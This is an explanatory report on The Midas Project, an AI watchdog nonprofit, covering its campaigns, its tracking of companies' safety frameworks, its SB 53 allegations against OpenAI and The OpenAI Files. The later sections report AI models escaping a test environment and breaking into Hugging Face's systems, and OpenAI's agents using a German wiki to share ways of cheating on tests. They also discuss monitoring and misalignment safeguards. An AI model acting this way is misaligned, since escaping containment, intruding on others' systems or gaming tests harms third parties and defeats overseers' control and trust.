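# The Midas Project: how an AI watchdog group works and what it has achieved

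## Taking corporate campaigning from animal welfare to AI

The Midas Project is a small American nonprofit that uses publicity to press artificial intelligence companies to behave more safely and openly. Tyler Johnston founded it in 2024, directs it, and was its only full-time employee in its first months. The group has no legal authority over any company, so its influence depends on how readers respond to its work. It began by campaigning against individual companies, and later tracked the industry's safety promises, investigated the industry's political spending, and compiled evidence about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025.

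Johnston learned corporate campaigning in animal welfare. He told Amber, a freelance writer who interviewed him while he still worked in that field, that he had studied English literature, spent a summer at the Good Food Institute researching investment in alternative proteins, and then taken his first job after college at The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals. The Humane League's main tool was the corporate campaign, which puts organised public pressure on one named company until it agrees to one stated change.

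As Johnston described it, staff begin by writing privately to a company to explain the reform, answer technical questions about hen housing and present evidence that customers want the change. If that fails, the group goes public with demonstrations, social media posts and opinion pieces in local newspapers, until the bad publicity costs the company more than the reform would. Each win makes the next one easier, because campaigners can show a competitor what happened to the last company that refused, and the competitor may agree before a campaign begins. The threat has to be credible, which in Johnston's view meant convincing companies that the campaigners would never give up.

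At the time, he told Amber that he did not know whether a public campaign about AI risk would be useful, or whether "we're ready for that".

### The theory of change in 2024

Johnston (2024) introduced the group on 13 June in *Announcing The Midas Project*, a post on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The post set out the group's theory of change, meaning the steps by which it expected its work to produce the result it wanted.

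The Midas Project began as a response to a market failure. AI companies compete so hard that even the most safety-minded of them rush and cut corners. Consumers broadly think the risks are serious and would like the industry to slow down, but they do not connect that worry with the AI products they use and have no obvious way to act on it together as customers. Regulation is the usual answer to a market failure, and Johnston called it the most promising one here, but governments were moving slowly and nobody yet knew which safeguards would work best. For the time being, safety depended on what companies chose to do. The group proposed to influence those choices by publicly identifying companies that lagged behind their peers, which would give them a reason to catch up. If enough companies came to fear such exposure, they would start competing for public trust, which people in the field call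 a race to the top.

Laggards were meant to adopt a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards each finding triggers. For example, a company might commit that if tests show a model giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, it will not release the model until stronger protections are in place. By mid-2024, most of the leading developers had published a framework or announced that they would.

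This was a modest demand by the standards of AI activism. Johnston observed that other activists tended either to dismiss voluntary policies as public relations or to call for a worldwide halt to AI development. He sympathized with the second group, and was then a volunteer and board member of PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. But he saw an opening for narrower pressure, aimed at one company at a time. He had no doubt that public pressure could be powerful. Protest had helped keep genetically modified crops and nuclear power from spreading widely despite the money behind them, though he thought the protests had gone too far in both cases.

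A published framework is only useful if the company sticks to it. A forum essay argued that companies would drop their frameworks as soon as these became inconvenient, and Johnston replied with three reasons to expect them not to. A company that abandons its policy looks untrustworthy to employees, partners and regulators. Large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they have set them up. And a company that has used its policy to reassure investors or customers may face legal claims if it abandons it, though Johnston added that he was no expert on this. The essay also pointed out that Meta had published no framework and had suffered nothing for it. Johnston agreed that the presence or quality of a framework had not yet brought any company public or political scrutiny. He had founded the group to supply that scrutiny, so in 2024 the central step of the theory had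 yet to happen.

### How well the cage-free precedent holds up

Johnston was hopeful because of the campaigns for cage-free eggs. Campaigners had persuaded virtually all large US food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and he called this one of the most cost-effective efforts in the history of the animal movement. He also noted that nobody yet knew how many of the promises companies would keep. Most had given themselves until 2025, so we can now judge fairly well how many did.

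*Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025), written for Open Philanthropy, which funds farm-animal campaigns, counted more than 2,700 companies worldwide with a cage-free pledge. More than 1,400 had already fulfilled it, including McDonald's, Starbucks and Costco. The report also said that Walmart, Kroger and Target had backed away from their pledges. According to Andrea Polanco's March 2026 evidence review in Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, companies had fulfilled 64% of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier by February 2026. For pledges due by 2024, the rate had already reached 92% in July 2025, so the rate for those due in 2025 itself must have been well below 64%. Some companies have dropped their pledges without announcing it. Ohlemeier (2026), *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, carries a Humane League release that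 lists Hershey and Campbell's as having met their pledges, and Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods as having removed their policies and missed the deadline.

Campaigners compile nearly all of these counts of pledges. The best independent check is the share of hens that are cage-free. USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026) puts that share of the US laying flock at 9.6% at the end of 2012, 12.7% at the end of 2015 and 46.4% in March 2026. It rose by about one percentage point a year before the main wave of pledges and by more than three a year afterward. Bird flu has recently killed far more caged hens than cage-free ones, which inflates the percentage, but the number of cage-free hens also rose, from 37 million to 146 million. USDA's figure for 2015 is higher than the 5% Johnston gave Amber, so the growth has been less steep than he suggested.

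It is harder to say how much of this the campaigns caused. Ten US states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs, and companies that sell there have to comply whether or not they made a pledge. Faunalytics cites 2018 work by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, which found that many companies made pledges straight after campaigns targeted them, that some announced them jointly with advocacy groups, and that pledges stopped when campaigning paused. *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* gives the most careful estimate. It follows 44 countries over 13 years and separates the effect of pledges from that of legislation and bird flu. Each additional pledge in a country is associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in its cage-free share (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). If the relationship is linear, a hundred more pledges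 would mean a rise of about 3.5 points. The work is not fully independent of the campaigners, since The Humane League hosts the advance plan for a study of this design on its website. But its findings are consistent with the timing of the pledges and the official flock figures, and together they make it likely that the campaigns changed what companies did as well as what they announced.

Many of the advocates who campaigned for cage-free eggs also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, a standard for meat chickens with five requirements, covering breed, space, housing, slaughter and outside auditing. Faunalytics reports that companies had fulfilled only 6% of those pledges due by 2025, and that 76% of the companies had published nothing about their progress. It attributes the difference from cage-free pledges partly to complexity, since going cage-free is one clear change and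 the chicken standard requires several, some of them expensive. An AI safety framework has more in common with the chicken standard. It has many parts, the company writes most of the terms itself, and outsiders cannot easily see whether the tests took place or what the results were.

### The campaign against Cognition

The group's first target was Cognition, a start-up less than a year old that investors valued at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, is a coding agent, a program that can browse the web, write code and run it without a person directing each step. Johnston argued that anyone selling such a system should at least test it for dangers before release. As far as the group could tell, Cognition had published no safety policy, and it had not answered the group's emails.

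So the Midas Project asked the public to ask the question instead. It called on Cognition to publish a safety policy based on evaluations, as leading AI companies had done. Supporters could sign a petition, share the campaign on social media or take on tasks from an online "action hub", such as emailing and telephoning particular people the group hoped to influence. The campaign followed the approach of the egg campaigns fairly closely, in that the group contacted a single company privately with a single demand before going public.

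In late 2024 The Midas Project reported on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, that its campaign had resulted in Cognition releasing an acceptable use policy. The campaign had asked for a safety framework, which would have committed Cognition itself to looking for dangers and acting on what it found. An acceptable use policy tells customers what they may not do with a product. Software companies routinely publish such policies, so Cognition might well have issued one without any campaign, and the evidence linking the two is the group's own account.

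That year the group also co-led a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its original safety and nonprofit mission, and it joined a campaign with the advocacy group Accountable Tech to make social media companies limit the spread of political deepfakes. Johnston did not claim that either effort changed company policy.

### Where the analogy strains

Readers of the launch post on the EA Forum anticipated several of these difficulties. One asked why the group had picked Cognition, which did not appear to train foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, and instead built its agent on other developers' models. This commenter expected the most serious dangers to arise inside the big laboratories as they used their own models for AI research, and thought that companies like Cognition would probably be bought or fade away. Johnston largely agreed, but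 he assumed that larger targets take more effort to win against, and the large developers are among the biggest companies in the world. Cognition, he argued, was making a risky product, was far behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. He said that animal groups had also started with smaller targets, getting local restaurants to drop foie gras before they took on McDonald's.

This answer depends on winning an early campaign. When a restaurant gives up foie gras, campaigners can cite that decision to the next restaurant. Cognition did not give the group what it had asked for, so the group had no win to cite to a larger company.

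Another reader doubted that the pressure would reach Cognition, because it sold mainly to other businesses and animal campaigns seemed to have moved only companies that sell to the public. Johnston replied that some of the movement's greatest successes had been with catering firms, which supply institutions such as hospitals and universities. These firms have a few large customers, so they fear losing even one university contract. He added that a public tracker listed 586 pledges from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. The reader withdrew the objection, but may have conceded too readily, because a bank that buys a coding agent has no students complaining about it. By Johnston's account, universities press their caterers because students care about hens, and campaigners can count on that concern. He told Amber that 94% of consumers call battery cages unacceptable once they learn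 how little space the birds have. The launch post acknowledged that people don't connect their worries about AI with the AI products they use.

The same reader also suggested, more constructively, that AI companies probably worry less about their public image than food companies do, and more about losing skilled employees to rivals and about restrictive regulation. A campaign might therefore do better to address staff, investors and policymakers than the public. Johnston accepted the advice. But the employees he would need to win over are also the people a hostile campaign is most likely to offend. He wrote on Manifund that one of the two strongest arguments against funding his work was that it might polarise the staff of AI companies and put them off safety concerns altogether. The Humane League ran no comparable risk, because few caterers care whether their kitchen staff believe in animal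 welfare.

Other commenters complained that the group's website did not say who was behind it. This was awkward for the group, whose first campaign accused a company of telling the public nothing. One commenter said that, for all a visitor could tell, the group might be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston answered that he had signed the post himself, that nonprofits disclose their finances in annual filings, and that campaign groups often leave out staff pages to protect people from powerful enemies. A second commenter replied that the groups Johnston had cited were old and famous, that a determined opponent could find the names in a minute anyway, and that a new group hoping to be taken seriously by policymakers needed to show its people and its funding.

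### Taking stock at the end of 2024

In an appeal for funding on Manifund, Johnston wrote that the group had spent less than $25,000 since the summer and had about $50,000 in the bank or in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on the long-term survival of humanity. Johnston sought another $119,000, mainly to hire a co-founder and a campaigner. Some institutional funders found the work too adversarial to support because it exposed them to reputational and legal risk.

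Johnston said, "We do not have a strong track record of success on our key goals", by which he meant actual changes in how AI companies govern themselves and test for risk. He argued that companies can ignore a campaign group until it reaches a certain size and reputation, and only then start to take the threat seriously. This is plausible and fits what he had said years earlier about credibility. It is also a convenient theory for a small group, because outsiders can't tell a campaign that is too small to work from one that would fail at any size. Johnston seems to have seen the problem. He wrote that without signs of clear impact the group would consider closing or moving to other strategies, and that he might prefer closing to carrying on indefinitely at its current scale.

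### From winning concessions to forcing disclosure

The Midas Project changed its strategy in 2025. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish safety frameworks by February. This was the outcome the group had hoped for in its launch post, an industry-wide commitment to the policy that Cognition would not write. Johnston graded the results on a public tracker and was disappointed. Many people had expected companies to compete on safety to win talent and trust, he wrote, but "I don't sense much urgency or rigor here". The frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were. The egg campaigners had faced a similar problem when the promises they had won came due, and like them Johnston turned to checking whether companies kept their promises. He now hoped his grades would show outsiders that some frameworks deserved more trust than others.

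By late 2025 Johnston was presenting transparency as the main thing to fight for. He made the argument on 27 November in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025), which also covered the group's collection of evidence on OpenAI and the subpoena. According to the institute's summary, transparency is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety remain elusive, and public pressure can work against companies much larger than their critics. If nobody can yet say for certain how to make a powerful model safe, campaigners who demand a particular safeguard may choose the wrong one. Pressing a company to disclose what it is doing is a sounder approach, because regulators, journalists, investors and employees can all use the information.

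The group's description of itself changed in the same direction. In 2024 it said that it used public advocacy to encourage companies to govern themselves better. The Midas Project now calls itself a "watchdog nonprofit" that monitors technology companies, counters corporate propaganda and raises awareness of corner-cutting. It still relies on exposure and assumes that a company will change its conduct to avoid being publicly embarrassed. But it no longer expects customers to supply most of the pressure, or counts a signed policy as the win. Its newer approach depends less on the public and more on evidence good enough for people with real power over AI companies to act on.

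## Checking companies against their safety promises

The Midas Project records what a company promised, compares that with what the company has since published or done, and publicises any gap. This suits a small group because most of the evidence is in public documents. Companies also find it harder to call a standard unreasonable when they wrote it themselves. But it is hard to fault a company this way if it promised very little.

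### The Seoul commitments and the tracker

The group began with the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies had made at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to define how much risk from a model would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risks below that threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. Each also promised to be open about how it was doing this and to explain how outsiders were involved in checking it. Each was to publish a safety framework showing all this before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

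As the deadline passed, Johnston published the Seoul Commitment Tracker, in which he graded each company on the quality of its written policy and, where he had evidence, on how it had carried the policy out. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results in a press release on 19 February. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. This is a strict test, since a company could publish a framework and still fail, as Meta did.

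Some of the vague wording that disappointed Johnston let companies limit their commitments. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Johnston told readers not to take the tracker's grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, still cited the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

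### xAI's missed deadline

In February 2025 xAI published an eight-page draft safety framework and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported this in TechCrunch on 13 May and credited the group with noticing it. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) followed a day later.

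The coverage did not seem to speed xAI up. In July it released Grok 4, then its most advanced model. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) drew attention to the missing documents. On 20 August, 102 days after the deadline, xAI (2025) published a fuller Risk Management Framework, which covered malicious use and loss of control.

Under one unusually clear rule in its new framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the AI Lab Watch site, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. A week after adopting the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, above the limit. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher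 reported this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article in The Midas Project's publication, Model Republic. She replied that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do.

The Midas Project drew news coverage to xAI's missed deadline, and xAI eventually published the document the group had asked for. But the company released a flagship model in the meantime and set aside the document's clearest rule within days of publishing it.

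### Watchtower

The group's tracker was built around one deadline, so the group uses Watchtower to follow what companies do afterwards. Watchtower is a public dashboard that lists changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of those policies, with longer analyses of particular cases. Recording changes also helps the group check whether companies are keeping the Seoul commitments, because the signatories promised to announce any changes in their approach and give their reasons.

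The group has also criticised the policies of companies it grades well. In July 2025 it faulted Anthropic's policy for unclear wording, late changes and thresholds it considered too high.

### When the promise becomes law

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises enforceable. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies must follow their published frameworks and may not make misleading statements about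 their compliance. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

California's SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, and the state has no inspectors to check whether they follow them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. A watchdog that reads the frameworks closely can therefore help with enforcement. The Midas Project tried to do this about five weeks after SB 53 took effect.

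### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High rating means a model could remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by finding and exploiting serious software flaws automatically. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place, and that the company had therefore broken SB 53.

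The safeguards concern misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. They apply when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company, where a model skilled at hacking might get around the software that confines and monitors it.

The dispute is about how to read a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table has one column for the capability a model might reach, one for the resulting risk and one for the safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. The risk column, however, describes the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions,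 such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column on its own, so a High rating is enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the columns together. It held that the safeguards address a danger that exists only when a model has both the High-rated capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

Other parts of the framework support each side. OpenAI can point to the heading of the safeguards column, which calls the measures "risk-specific", and to a second table, which proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating. But if the second table already covers that combination, the requirement in the cybersecurity row adds little unless it applies more widely. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI may use to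 show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should document a model's lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards process, and may not use it as a reason to skip that process. On balance, these passages favour the Midas Project's reading, but not conclusively.

The ambiguity, at least, was real, and it existed before OpenAI cited it in February. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay written when this version came out in April 2025, noted that the misalignment safeguards might apply only alongside long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". The essay is hostile to OpenAI, which makes it more credible on this point. Other readers disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group that OpenAI had also subpoenaed, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated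 California's new AI safety law*). According to Gallagher, the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High rating was enough. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after the fact, and so would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's own account is strong evidence of the breach.

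Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it had no robust test for that. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of internal experts. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence because it could not rule this out, but it took the absence of evidence as enough to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that conclusion, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped autonomy benchmarks. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release.

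OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### What happened next

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document meant to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company committed to rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three further violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

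This allegation is simpler than the February one because it depends on whether ratings are missing, not on how to read a table. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess the models, was the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. That does not explain where the ratings are. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework also has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned ratings privately, but outsiders cannot check this.

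California later sued OpenAI, but over other conduct. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation, and California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. The Attorney General sued in November. According to California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Both the suit and the group's work concern the gap between what OpenAI claims about safety and what it does. But the state sued over cybersecurity incidents, so the case is weak evidence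 that the February complaint prompted it.

### Incidents the laws did not reach

The Midas Project can check a company's promises only against conduct that is public. For example, in September 2026 Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-used German wiki and exchanged tips there on cheating in the company's tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over about two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story.

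Johnston told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents, generally within 15 days, but the duty applies when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage. European rules are broader, and the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki incident. OpenAI said it would write a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents. Johnston wanted legislators to expand the law instead, so that the public would learn of future incidents at any company.

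OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it too asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

### Companies loosening their commitments

Gallagher's article brought together the group's findings and argued that companies tend to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Besides OpenAI and xAI, she examined Google, which had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the group that its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep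 Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible, though the evidence is circumstantial.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

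Johnston argued in 2024 that reputation, organisational habit and legal risk would hold companies to their frameworks. Anthropic's decision counts against his argument, since the company had the highest grade on his tracker and still gave up its central promise. Gallagher sided with Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had predicted the opposite in 2024.

She concluded that SB 53 needs minimum standards for frameworks, independent verification and some barrier to companies weakening their frameworks. She also thought the $1 million penalty was too small to deter a company valued at $730 billion. The policy writer Dean Ball, however, considers the law's flexibility arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

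### Whether tracking changed what companies did

More companies now publish frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories. Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, was not listed. The tracker may have contributed to the increase, as may the approaching California law, SB 53. xAI's December 2025 framework states that it complies with SB 53.

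The best outside evidence on the substance of the policies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns on AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, so its grades are not neutral. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers run and modify their models. The finding on pauses depends less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies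 with the new ones, and Anthropic's own staff have explained its change.

Frameworks sometimes affect what a company does. In August 2026, after Astra reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, the company paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place. But the pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which gave OpenAI a more pressing reason for caution than monitoring by a watchdog did.

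Close checking may encourage companies to promise less. When xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, it gave critics a figure to check it against, and SB 53 adds the risk of a fine. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner compliance document, which according to Gallagher describes levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to particular safeguards. A watchdog that looks only for broken promises would find little wrong with that document. The Seoul tracker partly avoided this problem by grading the policies' content.

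## Investigating OpenAI and the AI industry's political groups

Beyond AI companies' safety frameworks, The Midas Project has investigated who controls OpenAI, whether its leaders are trustworthy, and how the AI industry tries to influence elections and legislation. It started with OpenAI's restructuring, which changed the legal relationship between the company's founding nonprofit and its for-profit business.

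### The dispute over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond that were reserved for the nonprofit's mission. The subsidiary had a legal duty to put that mission first.

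In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors would get ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would lose control. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an April letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the plan. Both officials supervise charities, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. In May OpenAI gave in on the main point and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation.

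It was still unclear how effective that control would be. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an essay on a letter from the company, reported that the nonprofit's board would be able to fire the corporation's directors. But it added that the nonprofit might no longer own the technology, and that nobody yet knew whether the people running the company would have a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit.

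### The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project published *The OpenAI Files* (2025) on 18 June with the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of large technology companies. The attorneys general were still considering the plan at the time. Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year, according to *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, an article in The Verge. The two groups turned this information into an interactive website of more than 50 pages, drawing on over 200 sources.

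The Files cover four areas, beginning with the restructuring. They argue that OpenAI was removing the cap on investors' returns because investors had made their money conditional on it, the kind of influence the original structure was meant to prevent. OpenAI had already loosened the cap by 2023, allowing it to rise by 20% a year, enough to double it about every four years, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures*. The Files also argue that the May concession would leave the nonprofit's board without enough authority to hold the company to its mission.

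The section on the integrity of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relies mainly on people who had worked with him. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within about a week. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had each told others they did not want him leading the company to AGI. On transparency and safety, the Files describe exit agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising OpenAI. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

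The fourth area is conflicts of interest, among the board members who would decide on the restructuring and in Altman's investments. *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, a summary carried by NASCUS, an association of credit union supervisors, mentions a list of start-ups whose business overlaps with OpenAI's and that Altman may have invested in.

As Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, news outlets had already reported much of this. The remarks by Murati and Sutskever had appeared in The Atlantic a month earlier, and Vox had revealed the exit agreements in 2024. The Files made the material easier to use by putting in one place what a journalist or a state lawyer would otherwise take weeks to gather. They are also one-sided by design. They collect concerns about OpenAI, so they can show that many insiders distrusted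 its leaders, but not how many of those insiders' colleagues disagreed.

The partners also differed in tone. In The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group's director accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and of self-dealing, while Johnston's statement was about the legal duty OpenAI owed the public.

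OpenAI's rivals had obvious reasons to want a report like this, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was suing OpenAI over its structure. The Files therefore state that they were produced without funding, direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and it subpoenaed the Midas Project later that year.

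### The open letter and the October 2025 terms

In August the Midas Project organised an open letter with EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations, and with the people who led the writing of *Not for Private Gain*. One of those people was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode (2025) announced more than 100 initial signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart and nine former members of OpenAI's team. The Midas Project now counts more than 10,000 signatures.

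In the letter, the signatories asked OpenAI seven questions, including whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first, what would happen to the profit caps, and whether the nonprofit's directors stood to gain financially. The letter reflected Johnston's growing preference for disclosure, since OpenAI could have answered every question without changing its plan.

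The attorneys general approved the restructuring with conditions in October 2025, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported. The Files had asked OpenAI to keep the profit caps, guarantee that the mission came first and accept strong oversight. OpenAI did not keep the caps. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' review of the deal after one year, acknowledges that the agreement with California requires OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profit, but doubts that the company does so.

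Oversight was the weakest part. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation, but almost the same people sit on both boards. The agreement gave the foundation a year to add one director who served only on its own board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of eleven. The other nine also direct the company they must oversee on the charity's behalf.

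The conflicts of interest also continued. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and another board member all held shares in Cerebras. The *Report Card* bases this on documents that emerged in Musk's lawsuit. A court could compel OpenAI to produce records that Johnston could not obtain from public sources.

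The better terms are hard to credit to the Files or the letter. OpenAI agreed in May to keep its nonprofit in control, before either appeared and after criticism from former employees, civil society groups, Musk and Meta. Officials who could block the deal set the later conditions, and they had been hearing similar demands for months.

### Model Republic and the paid influencers

The Midas Project publishes its investigative journalism in Model Republic. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, dated 17 January 2026, Johnston (2026) reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, had posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from going to China. Johnston saw signs of a coordinated campaign and asked whether someone was paying the influencers. Similar wording is a reason to investigate,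 but on its own it can't show that anyone was paid, because people who agree on politics often copy one another.

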